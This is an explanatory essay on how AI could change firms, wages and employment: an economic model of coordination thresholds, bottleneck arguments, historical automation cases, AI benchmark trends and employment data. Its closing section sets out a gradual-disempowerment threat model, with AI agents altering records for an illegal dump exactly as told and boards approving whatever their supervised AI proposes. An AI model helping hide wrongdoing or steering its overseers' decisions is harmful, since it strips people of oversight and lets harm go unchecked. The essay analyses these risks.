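### How a team can beat a more capable AI

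The example begins with coders and writers. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer has the reverse. The model averages the workers' scores for each skill, then combines the two averages with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

*L* = 2 / (1/average coding + 1/average writing)

A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and so has a competence of 5, although nobody in it has learned anything new. An unbalanced firm of five coders and one writer would reach only 3.6. Imas and colleagues call this benefit of complementary skills "mosaic intelligence".

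An AI that scored 4 at both skills would have more than twice the competence of any of these people alone. But a firm made up of copies of this AI would have a competence of only 4, and would lose to the balanced human firm if the two coordinated equally well.

This result assumes that the product needs both skills. If competence were an ordinary average, a coder alone would score 5 and adding a writer would not raise the score. The harmonic mean is reasonable for software that is useless without a manual, but less so for work in which one skill can make up for another. The example also underrates human teams, because averaging everyone's skills is like making the coder spend half her time writing badly. If people could divide their time between the two tasks as they liked, teaming up would raise output per person fourfold rather than 2.8-fold.

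Some evidence suggests that real people complement each other in this way. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news article about the model, reports that the DeepMind team tested 100 people on mathematics, verbal reasoning, science, pattern recognition, culture and economics. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary skills did 32 per cent better than random pairs.

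The first finding is surprising because it conflicts with the general factor that psychologists find in individuals' test scores. Short tests might explain it, since luck on a handful of questions can hide a real connection. The article doesn't explain how the team measured the pairs' performance. If the researchers combined the partners' separate scores, the 32 per cent leaves out any performance the partners lose by working together.

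The example then adds two coordinators. They would rank last on any test of individual skill, scoring only 1 at each task, but they have a coordination of 0.97, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. When one of them joins a firm of three coders and three writers, the firm's competence falls from 5 to 4.4 and its average coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.78. Output per member falls from 13.8 units to 13.0, because the coordinator does little coding or writing. But with one in each firm, the two firms together make 182 units instead of 165, so each coordinator adds about 8 units, although she would make only 2.3 on her own.

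### Four kinds of AI

These 14 people can work in either of two markets. In the large market, the price stays the same for any quantity that people alone could produce. In the niche market, buyers want at most 200 units. Firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 per copy. People refuse any job that pays less than 0.25.

Imas and colleagues sort AI into four regimes. Minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence) is at least as competent as the average person working alone and coordinates at least as well, but does not beat the best people at every task. Supercompetent AI beats the best people at every task, but its coordination is at most 1. Supercooperative AI has a coordination above 1 but does not beat the best people at every task. Superintelligent AI beats the best people at every task and has a coordination above 1. The table gives the paper's example of each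 regime.

| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent | Supercooperative | Superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Best size of an AI-only firm | – | 7 | 7 | no limit | no limit |
| Pay of a coder or writer | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Pay of a coordinator | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
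| Coders and writers in work (of 12) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators in work (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.97 | 0 |

With minimal AGI, an AI-only firm makes about 5 units per copy of the AI, compared with 13 per person in a human team, and nobody loses their job. But firms can copy the AI without limit, so the price of the product falls from 0.30 to 0.20. As a result, pay falls by 30 per cent for coders and writers and by 46 per cent for coordinators.

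The 30 per cent fall in pay in 新智元's headline is less alarming than it sounds, because the model measures pay against the cost of running an AI copy. A coder's pay bought 13.8 units of the product before the AI arrived and buys 14.4 afterwards, so she can afford less only of the things that AI has not made cheaper. A coordinator is worse off by both measures, since her pay now buys 6.4 units, down from 8.0.

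Supercompetent AI makes 35 units per copy, about seven times as many as minimal AGI, but its firms still have only seven copies. The price in the large market falls by about 90 per cent from its level without AI. Coders and writers move to the niche market, while coordinators join the AI firms and earn more than the specialists, though far less than they used to. A coordinator earns 0.48, of which only about 0.08 is for her coding and writing. The rest is for making the copies work together better.

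In the supercooperative example, an AI with mediocre skills takes over the large market, and in the limit of a very large market, a single AI-only firm does all the production. The niche market is too small for a firm of that size, so coders and writers keep their jobs there, in human-only and mixed firms. Coordinators lose about half their work because AI can now do the coordinating that made them valuable.

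Superintelligent AI also supplies the large market through one giant firm. Both coordinators are out of work, and the specialists in the niche market earn only slightly more than the least they would accept. Imas and colleagues say this describes AI around the threshold of superintelligence, and they do not consider how further improvement would affect employment.

The coders and writers keep their jobs in every regime largely because they will work for as little as a quarter of the cost of running one AI copy. If the lowest pay they accept is instead equal to that cost, a much less capable AI can put all 12 of them out of work.

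### Giant firms and vanishing firms

When coordination (*c*) passes 1, firms have increasing returns to scale, and a larger AI-only firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one. For a very large firm, the cost of making *Q* units then grows in proportion to *Q*^(1/*c*). When *c* is 1.6, doubling output raises the cost by only 54 per cent, and dividing production among several firms loses this saving.

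Imas and colleagues prove that as a market grows without limit, each firm's share of it shrinks towards zero if the AI's coordination is below 1. If coordination is above 1, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market itself, though a few small human firms can survive beside them. If coordination keeps improving, the large firms may later need fewer copies of the AI, because fewer can supply everything customers want to buy.

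In a market of ordinary size, raising coordination just above 1 has much less effect. At a coordination of 1.01, a large firm would produce only about 5 per cent more per worker than a rival one-hundredth its size. The supercooperative example looks dramatic because its coordination of 1.60 is far past the threshold. At that level, three copies with a score of 1.69 produce more per worker than a balanced team of coders and writers. Beating that team would take about 1,150 copies at a coordination of 1.05, and more than a million billion at 1.01.

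The same is true on the other side of the threshold. At 0.99 the best size is 174, but a firm of 10,000 would be only 3 per cent less productive per worker. Taxes, contracts or a good brand could easily outweigh such a small difference, so the change from small firms to giants would probably be much less sharp in a real economy than in the model.

Human-only firms can disappear at a different threshold, which depends on costs. Suppose an AI copy costs 1, people refuse to work for less than 1, and the AI scores 4 at both tasks. Balanced human teams make 13.8 units per person. An AI-only firm makes 12.2 per copy if its coordination is 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and 14.1 at 0.86, so it becomes the cheaper producer at about 0.852. All 12 coders and writers have jobs at 0.85 and none do at 0.86, although each AI copy is only 2.5 per cent more productive.

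At this point the AI scores 4 where the best people score 9, and it coordinates less well than the human coordinators. Its firms have about 11 copies each and still face diminishing returns. So mass unemployment in the model does not require superintelligence or giant firms. Giant firms can also arise without mass unemployment, as in the supercooperative example, where one dominates the large market while every coder and writer still has a job.

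Wages give some warning, because the specialists' pay falls from 1.14 to 1 as the AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to 0.852, and their jobs disappear only after that. Imas, summarising the work in November, wrote that the impact of AI will probably show up in wages before it changes employment or the structure of markets. But a 12 per cent fall in pay could have many causes, and people might not recognise it as a sign that their whole industry was about to close.

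Other models can also produce an abrupt change. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) derives one in which the human effort a task needs switches from growing with the size of the task to staying constant.

### Why some firms replace people gradually

The paper's other path has no such jump. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. People again refuse to work for less than 1. One mixed firm with 11 workers serves the niche market. At the start, about 4.6 of the workers are people, counting part-time work as a fraction. That number falls to 2.4 when the AI's score reaches 3.15, and to zero at about 3.3.

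A change that is gradual in this sense can still be fast. The AI needs to improve by only 10 per cent for the last person to leave, and AI models have often improved faster than firms could reorganise. The path begins after AI has replaced the human-only firms that used to serve the niche, so it leaves out an earlier loss of jobs that may have been more abrupt.

The two paths differ because of the shape of a curve that plots the highest output per worker a firm can achieve with each mix of people and AI. An AI-only firm is at the left end and a human-only firm is at the right. For simplicity, a person here costs the same as an AI copy.

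If the curve arches upwards in the middle (is concave), a mixed firm can do better than one with only people or only AI. As AI improves, the highest point moves towards the AI end and firms replace a few people at a time. If the curve sags in the middle (is convex), mixing people and AI wastes some of their ability, so they work in separate firms and only the two ends of the curve matter. People keep their jobs until the AI end rises above the human end, and then they all lose them.

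The curve arches when people and AI have complementary skills. In one of the paper's smaller examples, people score 2 and 1 at two tasks, AI scores 1 and 2, and they coordinate equally well. A firm of only people or only AI makes about 1.7 units per worker, while a firm with half of each makes 1.9.

When people and AI differ in coordination, a mixed firm makes less per worker than the average of a human-only firm and an AI-only firm. In another example, people and AI have identical skills, but people have a coordination of 0.8 and AI 0.4. A human-only firm makes 1.61 units per worker and an AI-only firm 1.10, an average of 1.36. A half-and-half firm makes 1.26. Coordination is worth most in a large firm, and adding poor coordinators keeps a firm small, so good coordinators are most useful when they work together.

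Better coordination raises output more in larger firms, which also creates a feedback loop. In the main example's formula, raising average coordination by 0.01 adds about 2 per cent to the output of a firm with six workers, but about 5 per cent to that of a firm with 174. If AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm has more and more reason to replace people with AI, and each replacement raises average coordination, which lets the firm grow further. If people coordinate better, growth gives the firm a reason to keep them.

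The curve can change from arching to sagging as AI's coordination improves. In that case, firms would shed people gradually for a while, and then the remaining human-only firms would all close at once. A government that saw only the gradual stage might reasonably but wrongly expect the rest of the change to be as smooth.

If the average shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their review of experiments held for whole firms, no point in the middle of the curve would be higher than both ends. That would not establish a sag, because the curve could slope steadily from one end to the other. They also found more synergy where people and AI did different parts of the task, which is where mixed firms should survive under the model.

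### What the results depend on

Imas and colleagues write that their results "are not empirical forecasts of market outcomes or technological developments." This is a fair description of the paper, but Imas's statement that wages will probably change first is a forecast. So it matters how closely the model's assumptions resemble the real economy.

The formula in the main example is only an illustration, and Imas and colleagues call it "a little 'ad hoc'". They prove their general results for a wider class of formulas, so the distinction between the two thresholds does not depend on this formula, although figures such as 0.852 and 174 do.

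Comparison with real companies shows that those figures deserve little confidence. Boeing had 4,200 engineers working on the 777 at the project's peak. For that to be the best size under the formula, their average coordination would have to be 0.9996. Either human organisations are already extremely close to the threshold for increasing returns, or the formula leaves out much of what lets people work together in large numbers.

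The second explanation is more likely. The model treats coordination as a trait that each worker brings to the firm, and leaves out hierarchies, procedures and shared records such as Boeing's digital model of the 777. AI agents may also benefit from being better organised. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid to act, earn or lose virtual money based on their contributions, and gradually specialise. The institute's researchers have used it for mathematics, finance and hardware design, and conclude that a group of agents may become more capable through better rules as well as stronger AI models. If they are right, a firm could cross one of the model's thresholds by reorganising the AI it already has, and tests of individual agents would not predict this.

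Researchers have only begun to measure how well AI agents coordinate. The paper cites an estimate by Toby Ord that a team's output grows in proportion to its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents would then raise output by only 39 to 60 per cent, far from increasing returns. Imas and colleagues note that this probably understates the economic value of AI teams, because it does not count the time they save. Results from small teams also may not carry over to the very large firms that the threshold concerns. For people, Imas and colleagues simply chose the values of 0.75 and 0.97 for the example, so we can't say how far AI is from overtaking real human teams.

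It is also uncertain whether any kind of work offers increasing returns at every scale. Research seems the most plausible candidate, because once one agent makes a discovery, every copy can use it. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that, for the same reason, making a discovery twice has almost no value. More researchers speed up progress only if they can find different useful things to do at the same time. Even if its copies communicated perfectly, an AI-only firm with a million of them would still need to find a million separate pieces of work.

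The paper supports its account with evidence from companies founded around AI, which employ 25 per cent fewer people than comparable startups. Highly skilled AI that coordinates poorly should lead to small firms. However, the model counts AI copies as workers, so it would define a startup with 30 employees and 1,000 agents as a large firm. Managers also make up a smaller share of the staff at these startups, which fits poorly with the prediction that coordinators become more valuable relative to specialists. Perhaps small firms need fewer managers, or their other employees now coordinate the agents.

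In the model, a firm must do all its own coding and writing. This leaves out the cost of buying work from other firms, which Coase weighed against the cost of coordinating it internally. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to cut the cost of using the market dramatically, which would favour smaller firms even if AI coordinated work inside firms very well.

All AI copies in the model have the same abilities, so only people can gain from complementary skills, such as coding and writing. A real firm could combine AI models with different strengths, and AI-only firms might then overtake human ones sooner than in the example. But the model also lets firms run any number of copies at a fixed price. A firm that needed billions of them would probably drive up the cost of computing, which would limit its growth.

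Imas and colleagues also use an unusual definition of equilibrium. An outsider may propose to replace the whole industry with a different set of firms, prices and wages, and can offer payments to consumers and workers, who accept if none of them would be worse off. The industry is in equilibrium when no such proposal would earn the outsider a profit. This definition guarantees that an equilibrium exists even when one firm is as large as the market, and that the outcome is efficient, so the giant AI firm only breaks even and does not exploit its position. A real monopolist could raise its prices, and real workers might lose their jobs without compensation.

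The model also allows fractions of firms. This matters little in a market with thousands of small firms, but it is a poor approximation where there is room for only one or two. For the specific numbers in the main example, the paper relies partly on computer searches for firms that could profitably enter the market. These searches covered 47 points on the path with the sudden loss of jobs, but only four on the gradual one.

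Imas and colleagues accept that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over a market. The same obstacles could delay the closure of human-only firms but might not prevent it. A rule that protected these firms for five years would be of limited use if AI firms became much cheaper in the meantime.

The model cannot estimate such delays because it does not include time. It compares the economy at one level of AI ability with the economy at another, and assumes that firms, workers and prices have fully adjusted to each. In the model, a change is sudden if a small improvement in AI has a large effect, but in reality that effect could take anything from a few weeks to many years. A firm that has become too expensive may keep going for a while on its savings, loyal customers and existing contracts,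 and somebody has to build the AI-only firm that will replace it.

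## The case for gradual change, and what the record shows

The DeepMind model can produce sudden change partly because its AI can do every task a firm needs, at least to some standard. Real AI still can't, and many economists expect gradual change for that reason. Most products take many steps to make, so the steps people still do limit the whole process, however fast the others become. The argument is sound, but it is as consistent with a long delay followed by a jump as it is with smooth change.

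### Nine steps out of ten

Suppose a job has ten steps that each take a person an hour. Machines take over the steps one at a time and do them instantly.

| Steps automated | Hours per job | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no limit |

This is Amdahl's law again, and with nine steps automated the limit is ten times.

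The last row is less reassuring. Automated steps aren't instant, so suppose each takes six seconds. A firm then needs about an hour per job with nine steps automated, but only a minute with all ten. Automating the last step makes the job about 60 times faster, while automating the first nine made it only ten times faster. A firm could stay at nine steps for a decade, making it seem that AI changes little, and then lose its customers to a rival that had automated the tenth.

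Such jumps may average out across an economy. If different trades automate their last step in different years, national output can rise smoothly even though each trade changes abruptly. But one advance in AI could automate the last step in many trades at once, for instance if models became much better at judging their own work.

### When quality multiplies

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed, although almost everything else on board worked. Economists call a production process "O-ring" when one bad component can ruin the rest. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply together to determine her output. When a machine takes over one task, she has more time to do the others well.

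Suppose a worker has ten hours for ten tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the product of the ten qualities. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 1. Working alone, she produces 1 unit. With one machine, she can spend 1.11 hours on each of the other nine tasks and produce 2.6 units. With two machines she produces 6 units, and with six she produces 39. If a unit sells for 1 and the price of a machine gradually falls, the firm buys none until the price drops to about 6.3, and then buys six at once. Gans and Goldfarb similarly conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even when the technology improves smoothly.

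The worker benefits from this. She now spends two and a half hours on each of her four remaining tasks, and does them so much better than a machine would that adding a seventh machine would reduce output. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think that indices that simply add up the tasks AI could do will overstate job losses, and that workers' income can rise while they are still needed for some tasks. The worker is protected only until machines can match the quality she achieves by concentrating on a few tasks.

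The order of the steps matters too. When an AI does several neighbouring steps, people don't have to pick up the work in between. But if it gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it gets a chain of five right only 59 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, that rises to 95 per cent. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that improving a single step brings returns only once AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile.

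### Weak links in a whole economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the American economy. Their most important number is σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If machines could suddenly do an unlimited amount of the tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, and nothing else changed, then

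output compared with before = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Unlimited free software, which is about 2 per cent of the economy, would then raise output by less than 1 per cent. Automating all the thinking that people do at a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth. Even with 95 per cent of tasks automated, output would be only 3.6 times as high. These figures are low partly because the formula leaves the other tasks unchanged, so people whose work was automated would do nothing. Output would rise further if they moved to jobs that still needed people.

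History gives the argument some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, yet growth did not take off. The percentages are rough, because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". Jones also points out, in an essay summarised by Conversable Economist (2026), that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. The productivity of the people who use them has risen far less.

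Their forecasts depend on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential task always requires a person. Infinite income is impossible, but the result means that nothing in the model would slow growth any longer.

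In the slower forecast, Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people always keep a few essential tasks. Growth is nearly the same in both for 75 years, then explodes in the first and falls in the second, so we could not tell from decades of smooth growth which future we were in. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints. Both groups could be right for a long time if they are describing different stages of the same process.

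### Chess players with computers

Chess offers an unusually clear record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both players consulted computers. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers. The computers evidently cancelled out much of his advantage.

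In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, did worse than strong players with laptops. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machines mattered more than the strength of either the players or the computers.

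By then, people playing alone were already losing to computers. The world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006. So for perhaps ten years or more, a computer could beat the best human but could still lose to a human working with a computer.

That period ended gradually, as programs improved every year and people found fewer of their moves to correct. By the late 2010s, few strong players believed they could improve on a top program's choices in a game of ordinary length. In correspondence chess, where players can take days over a move and may use computers, nearly every game at the highest level is now a draw. If a person's corrections are worth 100 rating points, the pair should score 64 per cent against the program alone. If they are worth ten points, the pair should score 51 per cent, an advantage that would take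 thousands of games to detect.

That looks like the gradual path in the DeepMind model, in which a mixed firm needs fewer and fewer people. But chess players don't have to justify a salary. A company would probably have dropped the human partner when her contribution stopped covering her pay, some years before it reached zero, and her job would have ended all at once. Chess also needed no reorganisation. The rules and the length of the game stayed the same, and anyone who wanted to stop using a human partner could let the program play alone.

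### Factories and telephone exchanges

Factories had to reorganise when they adopted electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers moved from this system to electric motors on individual machines between 1880 and 1930. Many owners changed little at first, replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor but keeping the shafts.

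The larger gains came from designing the factory around small motors. Without heavy shafts overhead, a building could be lighter and need only one storey. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. Newport recounts in *On the Dynamo and Email*, drawing on a paper by the economic historian Paul David, that factories took decades to adopt this design, though it now seems the obvious way to use electric power. Electric motors supplied only a few per cent of American factories' power in 1899 and a little over half by the early 1920s.

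Productivity did not rise in step with the number of motors. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War. They link this to the new kind of factory, which saved on buildings and equipment while raising output per worker, but they think technology alone cannot explain the timing. Owners of serviceable old factories also had little reason to replace them, so growing industries that were building new plants could benefit first.

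This fits a delay followed by a surge, but the surge still took years. It is better evidence that new plants mattered than that new firms did, because an established manufacturer could build a modern factory too. An established company could likewise set up an AI-only subsidiary and leave its old departments alone until they were no longer worth keeping.

Telephone exchanges had a different history. Inventors had developed automatic switching by the 1890s, but AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, began replacing its operators only around 1920 and took more than half a century to finish. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to the many connections between the operators' work and the rest of the business. Even after AT&T had adapted the technology, it was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved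 or towns grew. The change was very gradual nationally, but a local exchange usually switched from operators to dialling all at once, and most of its operators soon lost their jobs.

### Steady progress on tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of completing.

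From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, or tenfold growth a year. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

The trend has been smooth enough to forecast reasonably well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By March one model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. The November figure is within her January range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

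The pace at which AI time horizons are growing is also better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

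Even if AI's abilities improve smoothly, the way firms use it can change suddenly. If the length of the tasks AI can do grew tenfold each year, it would go from day-long tasks to month-long tasks in about 16 months, which is less time than many companies need to reorganise a department. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do an experienced employee's day of work. AI's judgement has lagged behind its performance on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

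### A leap in whole projects

Passing a test of one skill is easier than finishing a job. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent must complete each whole project, and people compare its work with a paid professional's. The main score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

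In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5 per cent, or six projects. By the following summer Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for the newest model, or about 99 projects. The score rose by 13 percentage points in under eight months, and by another 25 in the four to five months after that.

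Weak links can explain the leap without any sudden change in the models' abilities. Suppose each project has ten parts, one bad part spoils the whole project, and an agent's success on one part doesn't affect its chances on the others.

| Best result | Projects completed | Implied success on each part |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | 15.8% | 83% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 92% |

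Success on each part rose by only a third, while the number of finished projects rose more than 16-fold. If the agent got each part right 99 per cent of the time, it would complete 90 per cent of projects. Clients buy finished projects, so a freelancer might notice little for years and then lose most of her market within a year or two. The index doesn't show that this has happened. Its projects are self-contained, so they don't involve colleagues, changing instructions or the unwritten knowledge that the AI teammate lacked in the study by Qadri and colleagues.

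### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies use their own agents more heavily than almost anyone else, so bottlenecks should appear there early. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Staff may also have got better at choosing what to delegate.

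Results vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79 per cent of checks on training runs but only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks to do with running models. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the other, an agent would complete both only about 20 per cent of the time. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of activity because research has "many potential bottlenecks" (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

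Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI's performance looks much less dramatic in real work than on benchmarks. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, he extends METR's trend to a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's in-house data. The comparison is harsh if staff sometimes delegate vague or impossible tasks, since nobody could then succeed 80 per cent of the time at any length. But it is a good reason not to read a time horizon as the length of job a firm can safely hand over.

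Some evidence also counts against severe bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and judged that AI's help probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

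By Amdahl's law, if AI had made some of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, a 1.9-fold speed-up would mean that the rest used to take 53 per cent of the time. The result is hard to reconcile with a larger bottleneck, but a smaller one could still limit later gains. A step that used to take a tenth of the time, for example, would limit the total speed-up to tenfold if AI could not make it faster.

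### What the employment figures fit

Employment has so far changed much less than the Remote Labor Index. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but they did find that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to a November report by Head Topics, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

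The French figures fit gradual change within firms. A company that needs fewer junior staff can stop recruiting long before it dismisses anyone, and its headcount need not fall if fewer people leave. The Stanford result also fits, especially since the same three economists found a gap of 13 per cent in 2025 after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm. But the Canadian study shows that a weak market for young workers can have other causes.

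None of these studies is good evidence against a later jump. In the DeepMind model, human-only firms keep all their staff until AI-only firms become cheaper, though pay falls before then. Most of the period the studies cover was also before AI could complete 5% of freelance projects.

### Telling the two kinds of change apart

Total employment can fall by the same amount whether firms shed people gradually or AI-only rivals replace them. In an industry of ten firms with 100 employees each, 800 jobs remain if every firm cuts 20, or if two firms close and an AI-only firm takes their customers. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow individual firms and separate the jobs lost in surviving firms from those lost in closures. Tax and payroll records make this possible in many countries.

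They would also need to look at purchases. If a company closes its design department and buys designs from an AI-only supplier, payroll records show a surviving firm with fewer employees, although one organisation has replaced part of another. The records would look the same if the company moved the work to an AI-only subsidiary.

The mix of firms should also depend on how the change happens. If companies replace people a few at a time, many firms will have people and AI each doing a substantial part of the work. If AI-only firms replace human ones, in most firms either people or AI will do nearly all the work. A survey could measure this by asking what share of the steps in a firm's work a person still does or approves, which is more informative than asking whether the firm uses AI.

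Pay and prices might give an earlier sign. If specialists' pay fell while their employers still had plenty of work, that would be consistent with nearing the cost threshold in the DeepMind model, particularly if new firms with hardly any staff were selling the same product for less. If those firms kept failing because customers wanted to deal with a person, or because nobody could check the firms' work, the remaining bottleneck would be real, and it would be clear which step later AI firms had to automate.

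## Who directs an organisation when AI does most of its thinking

People could lose control of an organisation even if every AI system in it followed instructions. Directors, shareholders and voters would keep their legal powers, but they might no longer be able to judge what they were approving, or to manage without the AI. Companies already face a smaller version of this problem, because an AI agent that works with several people often gives way to a colleague who insists.

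### Why organisations have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of influence that people have over firms and states. They use one deliberately, when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. They have the other because firms and states can't function without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second kind matters more, although people rarely notice it because they have never lived without it.

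Firms need staff, and for over a century about 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour. Workers spend their wages, which gives firms a reason to make things people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, other governments might also find it easier to ignore their citizens.

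Organisations also depend on people's consent. Suppose a factory manager wants to dump chemicals in a river. He needs a driver to take them there and a clerk to alter the records, and either might refuse or ring a newspaper. If AI does both jobs exactly as instructed, he no longer needs anyone's agreement, and the company has lost a safeguard that nobody designed.

This dependence need not weaken evenly as AI takes over tasks. If AI does nine of ten essential steps, the people who do the tenth can still stop the company by going on strike. They lose that power only when AI takes over their step too. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse shortly before automation is complete.

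### Whether owners, boards and voters would keep control

An AI-run firm would still have owners, who could replace the AI as they might replace a chief executive. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began, yet lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can lose influence to newcomers with a better source of wealth, but most of those landowners could still run their estates as they liked, so it doesn't show that owners lose control of what they own.

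Owners can only use their power well if they know when to use it. A board that gets its figures, options and advice from the AI system it supervises may approve everything it proposes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same in government, where politicians could keep making the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections would continue but have less and less effect on what the government did.

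The law could require a person to approve important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues favour such rules but regard them as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one institution can reliably correct another. For example, a state could tax AI companies and support people who had lost their jobs. Those people would keep an income but depend on the state for it, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

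History suggests that dependence on people is neither enough to protect them nor always necessary. Slave owners relied completely on the work of the people they abused. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and remains a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before it found any. Institutions might therefore outlast the dependence that helped create them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human societies have done abhorrent things, but point out that even the worst needed enough living, cooperating people to keep going.

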